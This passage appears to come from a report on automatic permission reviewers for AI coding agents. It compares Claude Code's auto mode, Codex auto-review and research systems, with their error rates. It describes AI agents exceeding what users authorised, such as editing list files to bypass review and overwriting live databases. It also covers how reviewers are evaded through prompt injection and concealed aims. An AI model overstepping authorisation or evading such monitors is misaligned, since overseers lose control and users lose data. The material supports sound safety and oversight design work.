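The model also assumes that the person always answers correctly, no matter how many questions they have already answered, so the pairwise figure doesn't include errors caused by approval fatigue.

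## Can an automatic reviewer take the person's place?

In one experiment, Anthropic's automatic reviewer stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, while people stopped 13.6%. The reviewer is now the default in Claude Code on every plan, and OpenAI offers a similar one in Codex. In published tests, Anthropic's reviewer missed between 6% and 81% of harmful actions. Much of that range comes from differences in how hard it was to tell what the user had agreed to.

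### How Claude Code's reviewer decides

Anthropic's system, called auto mode, applies fixed rules first, according to the company's March 2026 description. These rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files. They also allow edits to files inside the project folder, on the grounds that developers can review those later with version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. A reviewing model checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

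The model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, and Anthropic instructs it to err on the side of blocking. Actions that pass this check run immediately. If the model flags an action, it reviews the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and its second answer is final. The second review is slower and uses more compute, but few actions need it.

The model's instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data, weakening security or changing things that belong to other people. They also include a few exceptions and guidance on interpreting the user's wishes. Anything the agent chooses for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

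When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After repeated blocks, the decision goes back to the person. If the reviewer returns no verdict, perhaps because a connection failed, the action doesn't run.

### Why the reviewer doesn't read the agent's explanations

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's comments or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the comments so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming the user had already approved something. An honest agent could also mislead the reviewer. If it has mistaken the live database for a test server, it will confidently repeat the mistake in its explanation.

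Anthropic removes tool results because attackers hide instructions in web pages and files. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious ones. When Anthropic tried including the comments and results, the reviewer became worse at catching overreaching actions. It missed the fewest when it saw only the tool calls, but then it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

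The drawback is that the reviewer lacks some relevant facts. In the risky-step case, it would have the developer's request for a restore to the test server and the agent's proposal to restore to 10.0.4.17, but not the settings file that the address came from. It might block the restore because nobody had named that address, but it could block a correct restore to the real test server for the same reason. The shop could avoid this by adding a rule that identifies the live database's address.

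Anthropic has since given the reviewer some facts that software collects independently of the agent, which add context without exposing the reviewer to the agent's arguments. The software lists a developer's unsaved changes before the agent runs a command that could discard them, and it reports whether a destination is public or private before the agent uploads code there.

### The error rates from March 2026

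Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and on 52 real overreaching actions. The 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. A third test used 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

| | Fast filter alone | Filter and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
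| Real overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Out of 1,000 harmless actions, the filter alone would block 85, while the full system blocks four. But the full system also lets through more than twice as many overreaching actions as the filter alone. That may still be sensible, because many users would probably go back to the mode with no checks if a reviewer blocked one in 12 harmless actions.

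The 17% is about nine actions out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only overreach that employees noticed, and the reviewer may also find the mistakes they missed harder to catch.

Most of the misses that Anthropic examined happened because the reviewer misjudged what the user had authorised. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request). The reviewer can take such a request as permission for a force-push, a command that overwrites the shared history of the code, even though the request doesn't mention one. It can also treat approval of one action as approval of a similar action later. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions but found no version that did more good than harm.

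A model that knew more about commands might still make many of the same mistakes, because the difficulty is in working out what a person meant by a short request. The person who wrote the request could often explain it in a few seconds.

### The retest by Apollo Research

Apollo Research, a company that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, later tested the reviewer for Anthropic. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the system it was protecting.

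Apollo then repeated the test with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, shared and unseen, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unseen attacks is more informative, because Anthropic could have improved the combined figure just by fixing the cases it had been given.

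Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so Anthropic cautions that the 7% isn't a miss rate for ordinary work. It also can't be compared directly with the 17% from March, which came from agents that went too far while trying to do what the user asked. A plainly hostile action may be easier to recognise than one that almost matches the user's request.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no error rates but describes problems that anyone building such a reviewer will face. One is deciding what it means for a user to authorise an action in a task that runs for days, when nobody could have foreseen each step at the start. Another is deciding when to step in. A reviewer that acts when a risky change first appears will block a lot of harmless work, but one that waits until the change is about to take effect has fewer chances to stop it.

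### AmPermBench and the 81%

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts about routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs, deleting stored files and restarting services. Each prompt has a fixed list of what the user has authorised. The prompts vary in how specific their wording is, how many items they could cover and how much damage a mistake could do.

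For example, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The user means job-dev-4812-a, but the system also contains job-dev-4812-s, which the agent must leave alone.

The agents attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected items outside the authorised list. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 (81%) through. Two separate problems contributed to this.

One was that 93 of the 253 actions were file edits, which auto mode allows without consulting the reviewer. The test environments recorded jobs and stored files in lists, which were ordinary files inside the project folder. When an agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the list instead. The agents weren't trying to avoid review, but 51 of the edits were unauthorised and nothing checked them. Auto mode allows edits inside a project on the assumption that they are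 easy to reverse, which is reasonable for program code but much less so for a file that controls a running system.

The reviewer also did badly on the actions that reached it, missing 64 of 91 unauthorised ones (70.3%) and blocking 22 of 69 authorised ones (31.9%). It therefore blocked unauthorised actions slightly less often than authorised ones, so its decisions on these cases were no better than chance. The comparison is a little unfair to the reviewer, because agents sometimes retried a blocked command item by item, which added to the count of wrong blocks.

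Much of the gap comes from how these cases differ from Anthropic's. The 52 actions from March came from ordinary work and had seemed wrong to someone. In AmPermBench, permitted and forbidden targets appear together under nearly identical names, and the information needed to tell them apart is often in tool results that the reviewer never receives. The reviewer may have had no way to know that job-dev-4812-s belonged to someone else. Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict the 17%.

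The benchmark is fairly close to real requests, though. Anthropic's own description says that auto mode blocks, for example, an agent that is asked to "cancel my job" and picks the closest match. In AmPermBench, auto mode missed 17 of 32 unauthorised job cancellations.

Overall, agents completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode, compared with 38 with no permission checks. The test used one Claude model, simulated tools and one attempt per prompt. Another model judged the actions, and a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44. Anthropic has changed the reviewer since April, so the 81% describes an older version. The test didn't include people approving actions, so it doesn't show that manual approval would have done better. Somebody who knew which jobs were hers and read the name would have had an advantage.

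### Letting the reviewer see what a command does

A reviewer that works from text can also miss harm hidden in a program that the command runs. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system called Caper that runs each command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's sandbox, runs the command there with the network turned off, and records which files changed and what the command tried to contact. A model then receives a short report of these effects. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

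In one test, a user asked the agent to run a project's database migration. The command was exactly what the user had requested, but the script it called also deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the script that did the migration.

Wu, Chen and colleagues tested 102 such tasks, each paired with a harmless version with the same request and command. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the reviewer blocked 1% of the harmless versions. Without the report, the same reviewing model allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions, because it had no way to tell the two apart. Asking the model to predict the effects reduced harm to 3.9%, but it still blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions.

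They also ran auto mode on these tasks, and 62.7% ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when the agent had no reviewer. But they replaced Anthropic's models with others for both the agent and the reviewer, so this result tests auto mode's design rather than the product. With Caper in the same program, using the same models, the share fell to 6.9%.

A trial run added only about half a second to each approved command. But it shows only effects inside the sandbox, and the online shop's live database is on another machine. A trial of the mistaken restore would show an attempt to connect to 10.0.4.17, but not what the restore would delete. That could still be enough if the reviewer could identify the machine at that address.

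### OpenAI's reviewer in Codex

Codex relies more on its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration based on OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and run without review. The other 720 would each interrupt the user under manual approval, but the automatic reviewer approves 713 of them and refuses seven. After four of the refusals, the agent finds a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stops and asks the user, who is therefore interrupted three times instead of 720.

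The reviewer is a separate Codex agent that receives much more information than Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the tool calls and their results. It can also take read-only actions to look things up, though it rarely does. In the risky-step case, it might open the settings file and find out whose address it contains, or it might equally believe the agent's statement that this is the test server. Anthropic found that this extra material made its own reviewer worse, but the two companies used different models and tests, so it is still unclear which design is better.

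OpenAI reports that its reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overreached and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The second figure measures accuracy only if the users' decisions were correct. If some users had approved harmful requests without reading them, a reviewer would score higher by approving those requests too.

After three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, Codex interrupts the agent's current turn. The user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer checks the retry too, and can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

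Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare the two products on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. With automatic review, attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and never against three Claude models. The reviewers don't explain all of that difference, because without any permission checks, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against the OpenAI model and only 0.09% of the time, on average, against recent Claude models. The Codex reviewer therefore stopped many attacks that would otherwise have worked, while the Claude models resisted nearly all attacks even without review. The comparison used versions from July, and the attack on auto mode that Rehberger later reported shows that a product can score zero in one test and still be vulnerable.

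Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled their reviewer into approving commands. They also note that it never examines what happens inside the sandbox, and that a model deliberately hiding its aims could write a request that looked harmless. They recommend separate monitoring for that risk.

### Predicting what the user would say

The reviewers described so far apply a company's policy to a user's request, but a reviewer can also learn what a particular user tends to allow. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people to decide which personal data an imagined assistant could share with other software, in areas such as health, finance and entertainment. They then combined two methods to predict a user's decisions. A language model used the user's earlier decisions, and a second method, of the kind shops use to recommend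 products, used the decisions of people with similar preferences.

The combination predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Its accuracy rose to 94.4% when it made only high-confidence predictions and left the other decisions to the user. For users with no decision history, it was right 66.9% of the time, and decisions from one to four earlier tasks raised that by 10.8%. Asking a new user a few questions early on could therefore greatly reduce the number they have to answer later.

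Predicting a person's decisions from their past ones works for preferences, such as whether a travel tool may know someone's birthday, but much less well for accidents. A developer who has approved twenty restores to the test server will probably approve the next one, and a reviewer that predicts her decisions from her history would approve it too, even if this one points to the live database. Accuracy is also a poor measure of such a reviewer when people approve nearly everything. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a program that always answered yes would predict 97% of their decisions correctly and prevent no harm.

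The participants' decisions weren't always a good standard to copy, either. Many gave the assistant too much access for what it needed, or too little. A system that learns from a tired or careless user will make the same careless decisions, even on days when the user would have been paying attention.

### Should it replace the person?

The best argument for an automatic reviewer is that it doesn't tire. It blocked the same share of dangerous commands late in a session as early on, while the paid testers refused a smaller share as the session went on. It also answers within seconds at any hour, so an agent with a harmless request doesn't have to wait until morning. It has also prevented real damage. Anthropic describes a long session in which an agent tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs and had prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs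 on hundreds of processors. The reviewer blocked the commands. An employee who had been approving requests for hours might have blocked them too, but that isn't safe to assume.

However, the reviewer has only the information in the session and its configuration. If a security team has closed a database's public access and nobody has mentioned why in the session, the reviewer can't infer that the closure was deliberate, whereas an engineer might have heard so from a colleague. People also leave out what they think is obvious, such as that "my old jobs" doesn't include a colleague's. AmPermBench suggests that the reviewer was weak in such cases.

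An automatic reviewer may also miss the same problems as the agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, the reviewer is usually Claude Sonnet 5, but if that model is unavailable, Claude Code may use the same model the agent runs on. Hiding the agent's explanations keeps the agent from persuading the reviewer, but two copies of one model could still misread a command in the same way. Neither company's published error rates show how often this happens. A person should in principle make different mistakes, though in Anthropic's experiment people caught very few of the commands that the reviewer missed.

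Automatic review also makes it harder to hold someone responsible for a decision. If an engineer approves a restore that erases ten hours of orders, her employer can ask her why, so she has a reason to read the next request carefully. A model has no such stake in the outcome. When it allows the restore, responsibility passes to whoever left automatic review switched on, and that person never considered this restore. This loss is real but easy to overrate, because being answerable protects the data only if it makes the engineer read more closely. If she approves by reflex anyway, the company can hold her responsible but has still lost the orders.

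How much these objections matter depends on the stakes and on which person the reviewer would replace. In the earlier example, one proposal in a thousand is harmful, each human review costs 50 cents and each wrong refusal costs $50. A careful person might catch 90% of harmful proposals and wrongly refuse 1% of good ones. With those figures, that person is a better choice than a reviewer that has Anthropic's March error rates and costs almost nothing to run only if a harmful action would cost more than about $11,400. A tired person who catches 13.6% of harmful proposals is worse than that reviewer however large the loss. But if the reviewer performs as it did on the AmPermBench actions it checked, the careful person is better however large or small the loss, mostly because the reviewer blocks so many good actions.

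Consistent with this, Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes production changes, and its current documentation says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. A company that follows this advice still needs someone who will read the approval requests properly. Automatic review can help by removing the routine ones, but a developer who has stopped expecting requests may be slower to notice when one matters.

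## Which actions should still wait for a person, and what should the request show?

Requiring approval for an action makes sense when a mistake could do serious, irreversible harm and the reviewer can tell a good request from a bad one. Few of an agent's actions could do such harm. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of its models' tool calls irreversible. Whether the reviewer can judge a request depends largely on what it shows, which in most products is still a raw command.

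### Reversibility and harm

Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they would do if they were wrong. Irreversible actions aren't always the most damaging. Nobody can unsend a delivery update that went to the wrong customer, but an apology will usually settle the matter. If an agent closes the online shop for maintenance, anyone can reopen it, but an hour's closure costs $6,000.

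A third question is whether a person can realistically review the action. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how Dayos, which sells office automation software, scored its own IT requests on all three questions. Dayos's agent resolves about 60% of the requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the last 10%, which include security changes and releases to live systems.

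Dayos classifies the first group as fully reversible, which is doubtful for passwords. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, changing it again won't recover what the impostor has already copied. Only the person who requested such an action confirms it at the time, and in this case that person is the impostor. A reviewer checks a sample of these cases every two weeks, which may be too late.

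The table applies the first two questions to eight things the online shop's agent might do.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Harm if it is wrong | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a draft product description | Yes, in seconds | Almost none | Allow |
| Move old log files to a bin that empties after 30 days | Yes, for 30 days | Small | Allow with undo |
| Send one customer a delivery update | No | Small | Veto window of ten minutes |
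| Pay a regular supplier's $900 invoice | Rarely | Moderate | Approval by the user |
| Email a discount code to all 20,000 customers | No | Large | Approval by the user |
| Restore a backup over the live database, after copying the current one | Yes, but slowly | Large | Approval by the user, who should be an engineer |
| Pay $30,000 into a new supplier's bank account | Rarely | Large | Approval by the user and a second person |
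| Delete the production database | Only from a working backup | Could close the business | Prohibition |

These are judgments about one shop. An owner who can estimate the losses can check them with the break-even formula.

A veto window suits the delivery update because, if nobody is watching, the worst result is one confused customer. Yan suggests, but didn't test, a short countdown for reversible actions during which the user can cancel, followed by an undo button. An email can be cancelled only during the countdown. A countdown would be a poor safeguard for the discount code, because a wrong code would go to 20,000 people if the manager was away.

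A second approver is useful only if they catch mistakes that the first one misses. If each catches 60% of bad payments and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 84%. If they read the same request and overlook the same things, they still catch only 60%. So it helps to give them different jobs. One can check that the shop owes the money, while the other phones the supplier, using a number from an old contract, to confirm the bank account.

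Prohibition means that the agent's credentials can't perform the action, even if someone approves it. A person can still perform it with their own credentials. Prohibition is better than approval for deleting the production database because nearly every proposal to do so would be a mistake, and the shop loses very little by making a person carry out the rare legitimate one. IMDA advises organisations to enforce limits like this in software.

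### Why the same action can be reversible on one day and not the next

Deleting a database is a recoverable mistake if a good backup exists. Suppose that restoring the shop's backup would take an hour and cost $6,000 in lost sales, while losing the data for good would cost $500,000. A mistaken deletion costs $6,000 if the backup is certain to work, but about $31,000 on average if there is a 5% chance that it won't. The best way to be sure the backup works is to restore it onto a spare server and check that the orders are there.

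A tested backup may still give little protection. If the agent's credentials can also delete the backup, one mistake could destroy both the data and the backup. If the backup is ten hours old, it doesn't contain the last ten hours of orders. A restore may also take far longer than the business can tolerate, as it did at GitHub in 2018.

A change can also become irreversible because other people act on it. IMDA gives the example of a change that leads to a contract or a sale. If the shop's agent lists a $900 camera for $9, someone can correct the price in seconds, but 40 customers may already have bought one.

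When the agent proposes an action, software should therefore decide how to treat it based on the current facts. Before a restore, it could check for a recent copy of the current database and make one if none exists. The engineer would then be approving an action that colleagues could reverse.

A fixed label for each tool is less reliable. Yan tested a model that sorted tools into categories such as deleting and spending, using only each tool's name, description and input format. When a rule forbade a whole category, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category and unnecessarily stopped 4% of the others. Asking the user whenever the model was unsure reduced missed tools to 11% but raised unnecessary stops to 7%. Many of the tools were deliberately hard to classify, so a typical set might produce fewer errors. But the model judged each tool as a whole, so it couldn't distinguish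 a restore to a test server from a restore to the live database.

### Designing actions that don't need approval

If the agent saves its work as a draft, nothing takes effect until a person approves it. The agent can write the discount email and leave it in the drafts folder for the manager to read and send. She still has to decide, but she can do it when she chooses, in a program where a wrong price is easy to see.

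A trial run shows what an action would do before it affects anything important. If the agent restores the midnight backup onto a spare server first, anyone can see that the newest order in it is ten hours old. Trial runs work well for files and databases, but they can't show how a customer will react to an email.

Delayed deletion moves files to a bin and erases them later, so they keep using storage until then. When the shop's disk is full, moving old logs to a bin on the same disk frees no space. Either the bin has to be on another disk, or an engineer has to approve immediate deletion.

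Spending limits should cover the total as well as each payment. An agent that can refund up to $40 without asking could still give away $20,000 in 500 refunds. Huang and Zhou recommend several layers of limits, from a sandbox around the agent to caps on its budget and number of requests, because actions that are safe individually can do harm together. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops online identity standards, South (2025) suggests credentials that expire after a set number of operations. These limit the damage even if nobody notices the problem in time to withdraw them.

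Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources specifies which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer in total, which is the base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits, so the head of human resources makes one decision a month instead of approving every payment. The limit on the total alone wouldn't catch an agent that paid two employees each other's salaries, because the total would be correct.

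### Approving a plan instead of each step

Some tasks have too many steps for a person to approve each one. South describes a marketing analyst who asks an agent to move an advertising budget to where it will attract the most clicks. That one instruction could lead to hundreds of changes within seconds. A person can instead review a plan that names the campaigns and the maximum amount the agent may move between them.

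People also seem more willing to object to plans, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them, compared with 3% of single requests. But approving a plan protects the user only if the agent follows it. South proposes that users approve a goal in ordinary language, such as booking travel for a conference, and that software translate it into specific permissions. Software can then allow the calls that fit those permissions and hold the rest.

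In the risky-step case, the developer would approve a plan to load last night's backup onto the test server. The permission would include the test server's address, taken from the company's list of machines. When the agent tries to restore to 10.0.4.17, the address doesn't match and the software holds the call. But if the agent fills in the address itself, the plan will contain the same mistake as the command, and the developer will approve that mistake hours earlier.

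A Google protocol for agent purchases uses a similar method. The user first signs an "intent mandate", which records the instruction, and then a "cart mandate" for the particular purchase. If the user has authorised the task in advance, the agent can produce the cart mandate itself, as long as the purchase exactly meets the conditions in the intent mandate. The signatures give both sides a record of what the user authorised, which is useful in a dispute, but they don't prove that the user read it carefully.

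How long an approval lasts deserves as much thought as what it covers. In Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project. This is odd, because a shell command can do much more damage than an edit. CodeBuddy partly compensates by asking again when a command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, for example because it has a second command added to the end.

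### When users write the rules themselves

A user could also avoid repeated requests by deciding once how the agent should treat each kind of action. In Yan's August 2026 experiment, which simulated a day with an assistant, one group did this by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. The table compares this group with people who decided on every action and people whose requests a model had filtered.

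| | Decided everything | Model filtered requests | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unwanted actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules had to answer far fewer requests than those who decided everything, but they blocked fewer unwanted actions and didn't reliably save time. They might save time over several weeks, because they would write the rules only once.

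Most of their rules were "ask", which left the decision for later. When the assistant asked, they approved unwanted actions more often than the group that decided everything. Part of that gap could be a selection effect, because anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no requests in it, so the requests went to people who were already more permissive. But this can't explain why the group blocked less overall, since the 39.6% includes everything the "never" rules stopped.

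Many people chose "ask" for private data when "never" would have worked better. Both private-data actions in the simulated day were unwanted, so "never" would have stopped them without blocking anything useful. Only ten of the 35 people chose it, while 23 chose "ask", and most of those 23 then let the assistant read their bank transactions and private messages. They couldn't have known in advance that "never" would block nothing useful, though, and across all categories, "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

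In 56 cases, someone had said before the simulation that the assistant should never take a particular action, but had written an "ask" rule for that category. In 24 of those cases, they changed their minds and approved the action. People in all three groups rated their control about equally high, so feeling in control is weak evidence that a permission system protects the user.

Narrower rules might settle more decisions. A shop owner may not want to allow or forbid all spending, but could easily allow payments of up to $200 to suppliers the shop has paid before. Yan suggests that software could detect repeated approvals for one recipient and offer a rule for that recipient alone. The user would need to consider the offer carefully, because the rule would be permanent and the earlier approvals may have been careless.

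### Limits on questions

Agents also use up people's attention with questions unrelated to safety. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested an "interruption budget", a cap on how many optional questions an agent may ask during a task. The study ran eight language models on customer-service tasks in four areas, with another model playing the customer.

They also measured how demanding the questions were. Each question counted as one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to another if it wasn't worth asking. Asking a shopper's size can be worthwhile, but asking for a price already on the product page isn't. A model scored the questions. When human judges compared conversations with equal numbers of questions and saw a difference in effort, they agreed with this measure 75% of the time.

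With no limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. Limits of one to three questions reduced the demand on customers' attention by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of their task score. Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand by only about 16%. An agent that also checked each question against a record of the customer's earlier answers reduced it by a further 13%, with little loss in score.

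The question budget doesn't apply to confirmations that the company's policy requires, and it shouldn't, because an agent that has used up its questions continues without an answer. It can reasonably guess which of two similar shirts a customer would prefer, but it shouldn't guess whether an engineer would allow a restore. A budget may still help approval gates indirectly, since a person who gets fewer trivial questions may read the serious requests more carefully. The experiment couldn't measure this effect because a model played the customer.

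### A request for the midnight backup

Suppose that the shop's database has stopped working at ten in the morning and the agent proposes to restore the midnight backup. In many products, the engineer would see something like this:

`pg_restore --clean -h 10.0.4.17 -d orders /backups/midnight.dump`

The command is exact, and an expert could work out what it does. The `--clean` option removes ten hours of orders because it makes PostgreSQL delete the existing tables before loading the old ones. Someone in a hurry could easily mistake it for harmless tidying. The command doesn't show that the machine is the live server, that anyone has placed an order since midnight, or that the disk is full.

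A better request would have six parts.

| Part | What the engineer sees |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Replace the "orders" database on 10.0.4.17, the live shop, with the backup from midnight. The full command is one click away. |
| Effects | The shop should reopen within minutes. Orders placed since midnight will be missing. |
| What nobody can undo | The loss of about 1,250 orders worth $50,000. No copy of the current database exists. |
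| Evidence independent of the agent | The disk has been full since 9:58. The disk's own test found no hardware fault. The last test of this backup succeeded on Sunday. |
| Alternatives | Delete old logs to free space (about two minutes). Copy the database to another disk before restoring (five minutes more). |
| Result of doing nothing | The shop stays closed and loses about $100 a minute. The stored orders are not at further risk. |

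The fourth row would probably change the engineer's decision. A disk that filled up just before the failure suggests a much simpler cause than corrupt files, and the fifth row lists a repair that takes two minutes. Reading the whole request might take her a minute, which costs the shop $100, far less than the $50,000 a mistaken approval could cost. But nobody could read this much for each of the dozens of harmless commands in a coding session. A request this long is practical only if the shop has already removed most other approval requests.

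An agent that has misdiagnosed the fault would leave the full disk out of its request, so separate software should fill in the facts. That software can take the machine's name from the company's list of servers, the number of orders from the payment company's records, and the state of the disk from the monitoring system. The agent can suggest alternatives, but engineers should write some of them beforehand, such as checking for free space before any restore.

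For the mistaken restore in the risky-step case, the request would need little more than two sentences: "This will overwrite the live shop's database. Your task named the test server." The developer can see the problem without a list of alternatives.

Tencent's CodeBuddy adds plain-language explanations to complicated commands. In an example in IMDA's framework, the agent proposes to back up a database. The explanation calls the command a "read-only operation" and says it will compress the backup, save it under today's date and leave the original database unchanged. This is much easier to understand than the command itself, but it omits a side effect. The file's name includes the date but not the time, so a second backup on the same day would overwrite the first. If the database had lost data in between, the earlier, intact copy would be gone. A person who trusted the words "read-only operation"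 would have no reason to check for this.

IMDA recommends short, clear requests instead of long logs, with a statement of the risk or a confidence score. The statement of the risk is more useful if the agent produces the score itself, since language models often overestimate their own accuracy. IMDA also suggests letting people edit a complicated plan before approving it, and requiring a written reason for high-risk decisions. In the backup example, editing would let the engineer add the copying step instead of choosing between a dangerous restore and leaving the shop closed. Having to write a reason might make her think, but she could also paste in the agent's explanation.

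There is still little research on how to present requests. A company could test the six-part request by planting harmful examples and comparing how often reviewers catch them with how often they do when they see only the command.

### What official texts require

The European Union's AI Act is the law that comes closest to requiring approval. Its Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override or reverse the system's output, and stop it. High-risk systems include those used for purposes the act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. Managing an online shop's database would normally fall outside that list.

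Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It makes an exception for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, where a mistake can do serious harm. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exemptions for some police and border work.

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation, 2026/1744, postponed the duties for the listed purposes by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The duties for other high-risk systems start in August 2028, and *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025) also gives 2028 as the year the act takes full effect. The amendment did not change the human oversight requirements. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticises the changes as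 mostly cosmetic and argues that the EU has only gained time.

South contrasts Article 14 with the impossibility of approving thousands of agent decisions a day. The two don't really conflict, because an overseer can have the power to override and stop a system without approving its actions in advance. But stopping a system can't recall an email it has already sent, so a company could give its staff every power Article 14 lists and still need approval gates for irreversible actions.

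Singapore's framework says more about where those gates should go. It isn't a law. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the launch statement from Singapore's digital ministry, describes it as guidance for organisations. IMDA considers continuous oversight of everything agents do impractical at scale, and recommends approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical decision
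- irreversible actions, such as permanent deletion, payments and messages
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal
- actions that a user has asked to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount

Its second category is too broad to apply literally. An agent that answers customers' questions sends hundreds of messages a day, and a person who had to approve each one would soon stop reading them. The delivery update in the table has a veto window for this reason.

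IMDA also suggests denying an action when nobody can be reached or when no approval policy covers it. That is a good default for payments and deletions, but a poor one for urgent repairs.

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies, researchers and government institutes, reached a similar consensus after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They concluded that people can't approve every action as agents' tasks grow longer. They recommended that people make decisions at defined points, based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and that agents need fewer approvals once they have proved reliable.

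### Can the approver fairly take the blame?

According to Conventus Law's summary, *Singapore's Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, organisations and humans remain accountable for agents' decisions and actions under the framework, and organisations should allocate these responsibilities clearly. But it is easier to name an approver than to give that person a real chance to make the right decision.

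Suppose the developer approved the restore that erased ten hours of orders. She was careless if the request clearly showed that the restore would overwrite the live database and she had time to read it. But if the request showed only an address and was her fortieth of the day, many competent people would have made the same mistake, and calling both cases "human approval" hides that difference.

One way to judge the second case is to show the same request to colleagues with similar training and workload. If most of them also approve it, blaming the person who answered won't prevent the next loss. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command. They were wrong to approve it, but an employer who knows about that result can't reasonably rely on a person's approval as its main protection.

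If being tired or uninformed removes all responsibility, approvers have less reason to read requests, and some may prefer not to know what they are approving. A fairer rule would hold them responsible for refusing requests they don't understand or passing them to someone else, which they can always do. Under this rule, someone who approves a database command she knows she can't judge is responsible for that choice. The rule is fair only if refusing is safe for her, and a manager who complains about every delay is pressuring her to approve.

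The company is responsible for the conditions in which people approve actions. For high-risk systems, Article 26 of the AI Act requires the organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. IMDA recommends that organisations check whether approvers have the expertise to evaluate an agent's actions, and track how often they refuse and how quickly they answer. These figures are easy to misread, because few refusals may mean that the agent is good, and a quick answer may come from an expert. They are better evidence about whether the approval step works than about who deserves punishment. After an accident, it would also help to know exactly what the request displayed and how many other requests were waiting.

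Often someone other than the approver had a better chance to prevent the loss. In the risky-step case, somebody gave an agent doing test work credentials that could overwrite the live database. That person probably wasn't answering forty requests a day, and could have checked what the credentials allowed. They deserve most of the blame, rather than a developer who had a few seconds to recognise an address.
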